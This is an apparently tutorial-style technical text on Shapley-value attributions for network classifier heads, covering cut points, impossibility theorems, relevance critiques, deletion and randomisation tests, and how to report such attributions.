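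Attributing a prediction to the inputs again requires choosing a baseline, this time an image or a set of images. Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of small photographs with two baselines, an all-black image and 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels got little credit with the black baseline, because they hardly differ from their replacements, and much more with the training images.

Even scores for individual pixels cover only the part of a system that the software traces. Almalioglu, Turan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based robust positioning for all-weather autonomous driving*, built a system that estimates a vehicle's movement from cameras, radar and lidar. They passed contributions backwards through one camera module, which estimates how far away objects are, and found that training with radar or lidar made it give more weight to cars and road edges. A separate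 module estimates movement from the camera images, so the scores explain only the estimated distances.

### Cutting the network earlier

A developer can move the cut point back from the head. The explanation then covers more layers, each coalition takes more compute to evaluate, and the encoder-substitution argument applies to fewer layers. The argument stops applying only when the cut reaches the input. If two networks differ only in their first six layers, and those layers produce the same vectors for the image and the background, both networks get the same scores at a cut after layer six, whether those layers responded to a lesion or to a marker.

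An earlier cut can also mean more players. In SHAP's VGG16 tutorial, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has become 128 grids of 112 by 112 numbers at the cut point. That is about 1.6 million values, roughly ten times as many as in the image. The tutorial's gradient method uses 200 samples per explanation, far fewer than Kernel SHAP would need if each value were a separate player.

Grouping the values by position makes the number of players manageable. In a vision transformer with 12 layers, a developer could cut after the sixth and treat the vector at each of the 196 patch positions as one player. The scores would form a map that looks like an explanation of the image, but attention moves information between positions. By the sixth layer, the vector at the lesion's position may also contain information about a marker in the corner, and its score would include the effect of both. Mixing is more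 limited in a convolutional network, where each position draws on a surrounding area that grows from layer to layer.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) measured how the choice of layer affects such maps. In one test, the researchers arranged images of different classes in a grid and checked how much of the attribution for a class fell on the right image. They tested VGG11 and ResNet18 at the input, a middle layer and the last layer that still has a spatial grid. Occlusion, which hides one part at a time and records the change in the output, located the right image better at later layers, as did most methods that build their maps from a layer's activations.

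A follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), repeated the comparison on the larger networks VGG19 and ResNet152. It notes that researchers usually apply gradient and occlusion methods at the input and activation methods at the final layer. Differences between two published attribution maps may therefore come from the layers as much as from the methods.

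Even when a map at a later layer locates the object better, it is no more complete as an explanation, because it is coarser and leaves out how the network computed that layer's input. The 2022 study suggests that activation methods may improve at later layers simply because the activations are better located there. If so, the earlier layers have already partly found the object, and the map shows the result without explaining how they found it.

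Another approach treats the encoder's own parts as the players. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores each neuron by its contribution to a network's correct and incorrect predictions, and uses an adaptive algorithm to reduce the number of evaluations. The researchers used it to find neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities and neurons that make a network vulnerable to attacks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) describes a related method for testing networks. It calls a neuron "excitable" if its Shapley value exceeds a chosen threshold, and treats the neurons with the largest effects on the model's error as the most responsible for changes in its predictions.

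Removing a neuron inside the encoder changes what the later layers compute, so the encoder has to run again for each coalition. The encoder-substitution argument no longer applies in its original form, because two encoders with the same outputs can respond differently when they lose a neuron. A neuron's score also includes its effects through later neurons. If one neuron detects the marker, a second passes the signal on, and the output needs both, each gets half the credit.

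These scores can direct a developer to the part of an encoder that causes an error, but they do not show what in the scan activates that part. A neuron that responds to the hospital's marker could have the highest score without anyone knowing what it responds to. Finding out requires running the encoder on scans with and without the marker.

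## What can be inferred from attributions, and how to test it

Suppose that Kernel SHAP gives coordinate 17 of the fox's embedding a score of 0.9. A user might draw any of these conclusions:

- The coordinate's exact Shapley value is close to 0.9.
- The head responds to the coordinate in a particular way. For example, the fox logit would fall if the coordinate fell slightly.
- The network recognises the fox by its pointed ears, which coordinate 17 detects.

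Evidence for one of these conclusions is not evidence for the others, so each needs its own tests.

| Conclusion | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The estimate is accurate | Repeat the run with other seeds, or compare it with exact values |
| The score describes the head's behaviour | Change coordinates and run the head again |
| The behaviour has the supposed cause | Edit the input, or remove internal features and test on new data |

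Comparing attribution methods with one another is a weaker test than it seems. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, but the methods may have been computing different quantities. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, with the same players, value function and baseline, and then measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement needs another explanation only if it remains after these checks.

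### An impossibility theorem for small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods and models, scores do not reliably predict the effect of small changes, although people often use them for this. For example, one cannot reliably infer from a positive score for income that a higher income would improve an applicant's chances, or from a zero score for a watermark on an X-ray that the network ignores it.

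The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete, meaning they satisfy the efficiency property, and linear. Here, a method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP with the interventional value function satisfy both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional values but do not prove one.

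The model class must also be flexible enough to allow the behaviours that the user wants to tell apart within a small neighbourhood of the feature's actual value, and piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Some of the baseline values must also lie outside the neighbourhood.

Now take any rule that looks only at the scores and decides whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let its specificity be its lowest probability of being right over all the rising models, and its sensitivity the lowest over all the falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

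$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all.

### The proof idea in one dimension

Suppose a head has one coordinate, which is 0 for the image and 3 for the baseline, and the user wants to know how the output changes as the coordinate moves between −1 and 1. Consider three functions that each follow a straight line on this interval and continue in another straight line from 1 to 3.

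| Behaviour near 0 | $h(0)$ | $h(1)$ | $h(3)$ | Score, $h(0) - h(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Falling | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

By completeness, each score equals $h(0) - h(3)$, which is 2 for all three functions. Suppose a rule outputs "rising" with probability $p$ when the score is 2. It is correct with probability $p$ for the rising function and $1-p$ for the falling one, so its average accuracy over the two is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

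The argument also works for values other than 2. For example, setting $h(3) = 0$ gives all three functions a score of zero, although two of them respond to the coordinate. If the model has more coordinates, we can add a separate function of each additional one, and by linearity the original coordinate's score stays the same.

The score fails here because it compares the output at 0 with the output at 3, while the user is asking about points near 0. The gradient at 0 distinguishes the three functions because it is 1, 0 or −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. Their theorem is therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as ruling out any attribution method with a small set of desirable properties.

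### Do trained networks behave this way?

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and training might not produce the functions that make attributions unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. On the tabular data, they ran Kernel SHAP with 500 coalitions and 100 background examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output.

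SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

To test direction, Bilodeau and colleagues followed applied studies and predicted that the output would rise with a feature if its score exceeded a threshold. For a linear model and a threshold of zero, this rule is right only when the feature's value is above its mean, or about half the time, because below the mean the score and the weight have opposite signs. Dividing the score by $z_i - \bar z_i$ would recover the weight exactly. Some of the poor results may therefore come from this rule rather than from the scores. The theorem still holds, because it covers every rule, including those that use the baseline.

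*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without choosing a particular question about the model. It considers a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The prediction rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex, measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

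A linear head is the most favourable case. If a coordinate has a score of 1, a value of 3 and a background mean of 1, its weight must be $1/(3-1) = 0.5$. One complete explanation therefore determines the weight of every coordinate that differs from its mean, and these weights predict the effect of any change to those coordinates. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because a linear function has a constant slope between the image and the baseline. But a developer who has access to the head can read the weights directly.

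*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed. This is another reason to group the coordinates of an embedding, if the user has a way of choosing the groups.

### Querying the head directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To test whether a model responds to a feature, one can try random values near the feature's actual value and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. If the output's rate of change has a known limit, the probability of missing a real response shrinks exponentially with the number of trials.

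In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can change no faster than the input, a test with about 20,000 evaluations detects over 90% of sensitive models without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the test can't cover all 768 coordinates of an embedding jointly.

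For a small head, though, 20,000 evaluations take little compute. With 512 hidden units and ten classes, they need about 8 billion multiply-adds, less than half of one forward pass through ViT-B/16. Varying each of the 768 input coordinates separately over 20 values takes 15,360 evaluations, while Kernel SHAP takes 358,400 with its default budget and 100 background examples.

Changing one coordinate at a time can miss effects that Shapley values include. If a head returns the larger of two coordinates and both are 1, lowering either one alone changes nothing, but lowering both reduces the output. With a baseline of zeros, each coordinate has a Shapley value of 0.5. Both results are correct, because the one-at-a-time test measures a coordinate's effect only while the other stays at 1, and the Shapley value also averages in its effect when the other is at baseline.

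### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another criticism compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a set of features as sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the class, or to change the class with as few feature changes as possible.

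One of their examples has two features and three classes, which they number 0, 3 and 4.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the input $(1,1)$, the prediction is class 3. Only $x_1$ is relevant, because the class is 3 whenever $x_1 = 1$ and never otherwise. If all four inputs are equally likely, the value function is $v(\emptyset) = 2.5$, $v(\{1\}) = 3$, $v(\{2\}) = 3.5$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 3$, so

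$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(3 - 2.5) + (3 - 3.5)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(3.5 - 2.5) + (3 - 3)\big] = 0.5.$$

The relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant one does not. These are exact Shapley values, so more sampling would not help.

One objection is that the calculation averages class numbers, and an average of 2.5 means nothing if 0, 3 and 4 are only names. A user would normally explain the score for one class. If the output is 1 for class 3 and 0 for the other classes, the Shapley values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which agrees with the logical definition. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that such examples can look artificial, but reply that arbitrarily many examples exist among classifiers with only two classes. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had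 already argued that irrelevant features can have non-zero scores and relevant features can have scores of zero.

A two-class example shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if either of two features is 1, and the input is $(1,0)$. Fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_2$ has a Shapley value of −0.125, because $x_2 = 0$ makes an output of 1 less likely when $x_1$ is unknown. Neither result refutes the other, because relevance depends on whether a feature is needed to guarantee the class, while the Shapley value measures how far the feature moves the output from its average.

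Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. They counted the inputs where at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. They found 151 among 768 inputs to the medical tree (19.7%) and 82 among 486 inputs to the fruit tree (16.8%). On classifiers built from five other datasets, the rate was between 11.5% and 33.3%.

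The counts for the two trees weight every possible combination of feature values equally, so the rate among real patients could be quite different. But the reversals aren't always tiny. For one patient without petechiae (small spots on the skin), their absence was irrelevant to the diagnosis but scored −0.143, while two relevant features each scored 0.045. In some other patients, petechiae are sufficient for the tree to output a positive diagnosis, so their absence plausibly lowers the average output, as $x_2 = 0$ does in the example above. A user who wants to know which facts guarantee the diagnosis should compute the sufficient sets rather than Shapley values.

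### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring players first and records how quickly the output falls. If the output falls no faster than when players are removed in random order, the ranking is of little use. Like Kernel SHAP scores, the test result depends on the values that replace the removed players.

For the head $h(z) = z_1 + 2z_2 + z_1z_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the scores with a baseline of zeros are $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$. The test therefore removes coordinate 2, then 1, then 3. These are the outputs with zeros as replacements and with $(1,0,0)$:

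| Replacement and order | None removed | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, by score | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zeros, average over random orders | 4 | 2.33 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,0,0)$, by score | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $(1,0,0)$, average over random orders | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When zeros replace the removed coordinates, the ranking beats random removal at both intermediate steps. With the other replacement, its advantage disappears after the first step because replacing coordinate 1 no longer changes anything.

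The test is circular if it uses the same replacement as the attribution, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues' loan-default test did. In a linear head, following the order of the exact scores then lowers the output at least as fast as any other order, even if the baseline is poorly chosen. Such a test can show that Kernel SHAP estimated the scores badly, but not whether the baseline was appropriate. To check the baseline, a developer has to repeat the test with other replacements, such as the embeddings of randomly chosen images.

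Deletion also produces unrealistic embeddings, which can themselves lower the output. To avoid this, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-scored features from both the training and test data, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. Retraining a linear head on stored embeddings takes little time. Sarpong and Commey's description of retraining as very computationally demanding applies to whole networks.

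However, retraining the head measures whether the removed coordinates carried information that the others lack, which is different from whether the original head used them. If two coordinates are always equal and the original head uses only one, removing the one it uses causes no loss after retraining, because the new head can use the other. The removed coordinate's attribution score was still correct for the original head.

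### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, stayed almost the same when the later layers were random.

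Failing the check is a serious problem, but passing it is weak evidence. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative random maps can score highly on this kind of test. They also found that randomising the later layers tends to preserve which channels have large activations, so even a good explanation should change only to a limited degree. They warned against using the check as the main criterion for choosing a method. Sarpong and Commey likewise call it necessary but not sufficient.

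For a linear head, the exact Shapley values are $w_i(z_i - \bar z_i)$. Randomizing the weights changes every score, so these values should pass a weight-randomization test whether or not the explanation is useful. The measured similarity between old and new scores depends on whether the scores keep their signs. Suppose the old weights, the new weights and the differences $z_i - \bar z_i$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is then close to 0, but between their absolute values it is about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, because both sets contain the same differences. An analyst who plots absolute scores could wrongly conclude that the method ignores the weights.

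The check also shows little about the encoder, because two different encoders can lead to the same scores, as the lesion and marker encoders did.

### Finding unintended cues

People often use attributions to find out whether a network relies on something it should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this use with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly, a linear head on features from a pretrained network that distinguished wolves from huskies. In the 20 training images, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

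"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment in which 27 graduate students saw ten test predictions, including a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the predictions again without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from having longer to think. Snow was also an easy cue to see. The explanations highlighted image regions, so they covered the encoder as well as the classifier head, and the students could not have recognised snow in a list of embedding coordinates.

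Later studies were less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked people to judge whether image classifiers were fit for use. Participants failed to identify defective classifiers from the attributions and relied mainly on the predicted labels. In a 2022 study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks with planted spurious cues. The explanations were ineffective at revealing a cue that the user did not already know to look for, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also made a network appear to rely on a cue when it did not.

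Planting a cue is still a good way to test an attribution method, because the researcher knows the right answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text by Bastings and colleagues, in which researchers insert words that predict the label into the training data, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. The confirmation step is essential because a low score could otherwise mean either that the method missed the cue or that the model never learned it.

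Removing a suspected cue from the network and testing on data where the cue no longer helps gives stronger evidence about what caused a prediction. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (ICLR 2025) does this with a method called SHIFT. The paper trains a linear head on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women, so the head can use gender instead of profession.

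SHIFT estimates which sparse autoencoder features inside the language model have the largest effects on the head's output. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and switches off the features they judge irrelevant to the profession. On test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, this raised accuracy from about 62% to 88%. Retraining the head with those features switched off raised accuracy to 93%, about the same as a head trained on balanced data. Switching off randomly chosen features made almost no difference.

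SHIFT does not estimate Shapley values, so the experiment does not validate Kernel SHAP. It shows that scores can help find features to examine, if someone then changes those features and measures the result. The person examining the features also had to know that gender was an unintended cue. Otherwise, a feature for female pronouns might have seemed a reasonable sign of a nurse's biography.

### What to report with a head attribution

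To judge these conclusions, readers need to know how the researchers computed the scores. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and output, the players, the baseline, the value function, the sampling method, the method's mathematical properties, the approximation error, a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

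The checklist covers attribution in general, so a head attribution needs a few additions. The most important is the cut point. The list also doesn't mention the SHAP library's default of returning only ten non-zero scores. For the fox classifier, a report could state the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Cut point | After the last normalisation layer of ViT-B/16; the encoder is not explained |
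| Output and its scale | Fox logit minus wolf logit |
| Players and display | 768 separate coordinates, with signed scores |
| Background | Embeddings of 100 wolf images, chosen at random |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Estimator and budget | Kernel SHAP with paired sampling, 7,680 coalitions |
| Regularisation | None (`l1_reg=False`) |
| Repeat-run error | Standard deviation of each score over five seeds |
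| Checks of behaviour | Deletion test with replacements from other images, compared with random removal |

Researchers who use the exact formula for a linear head can omit the entries for budget, regularisation and repeat-run error. They still have to describe the background, since the exact scores depend on it.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the item on failure modes with a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The example report names both features and includes a warning that their scores may understate their joint effect. For an embedding, a list of correlated pairs could have thousands of entries, so comparing the head's outputs on mixed and real embeddings would be more useful. If a report on an embedding gives coordinate 17 a name such as "ears", it should describe the edited images or other tests that support the name.
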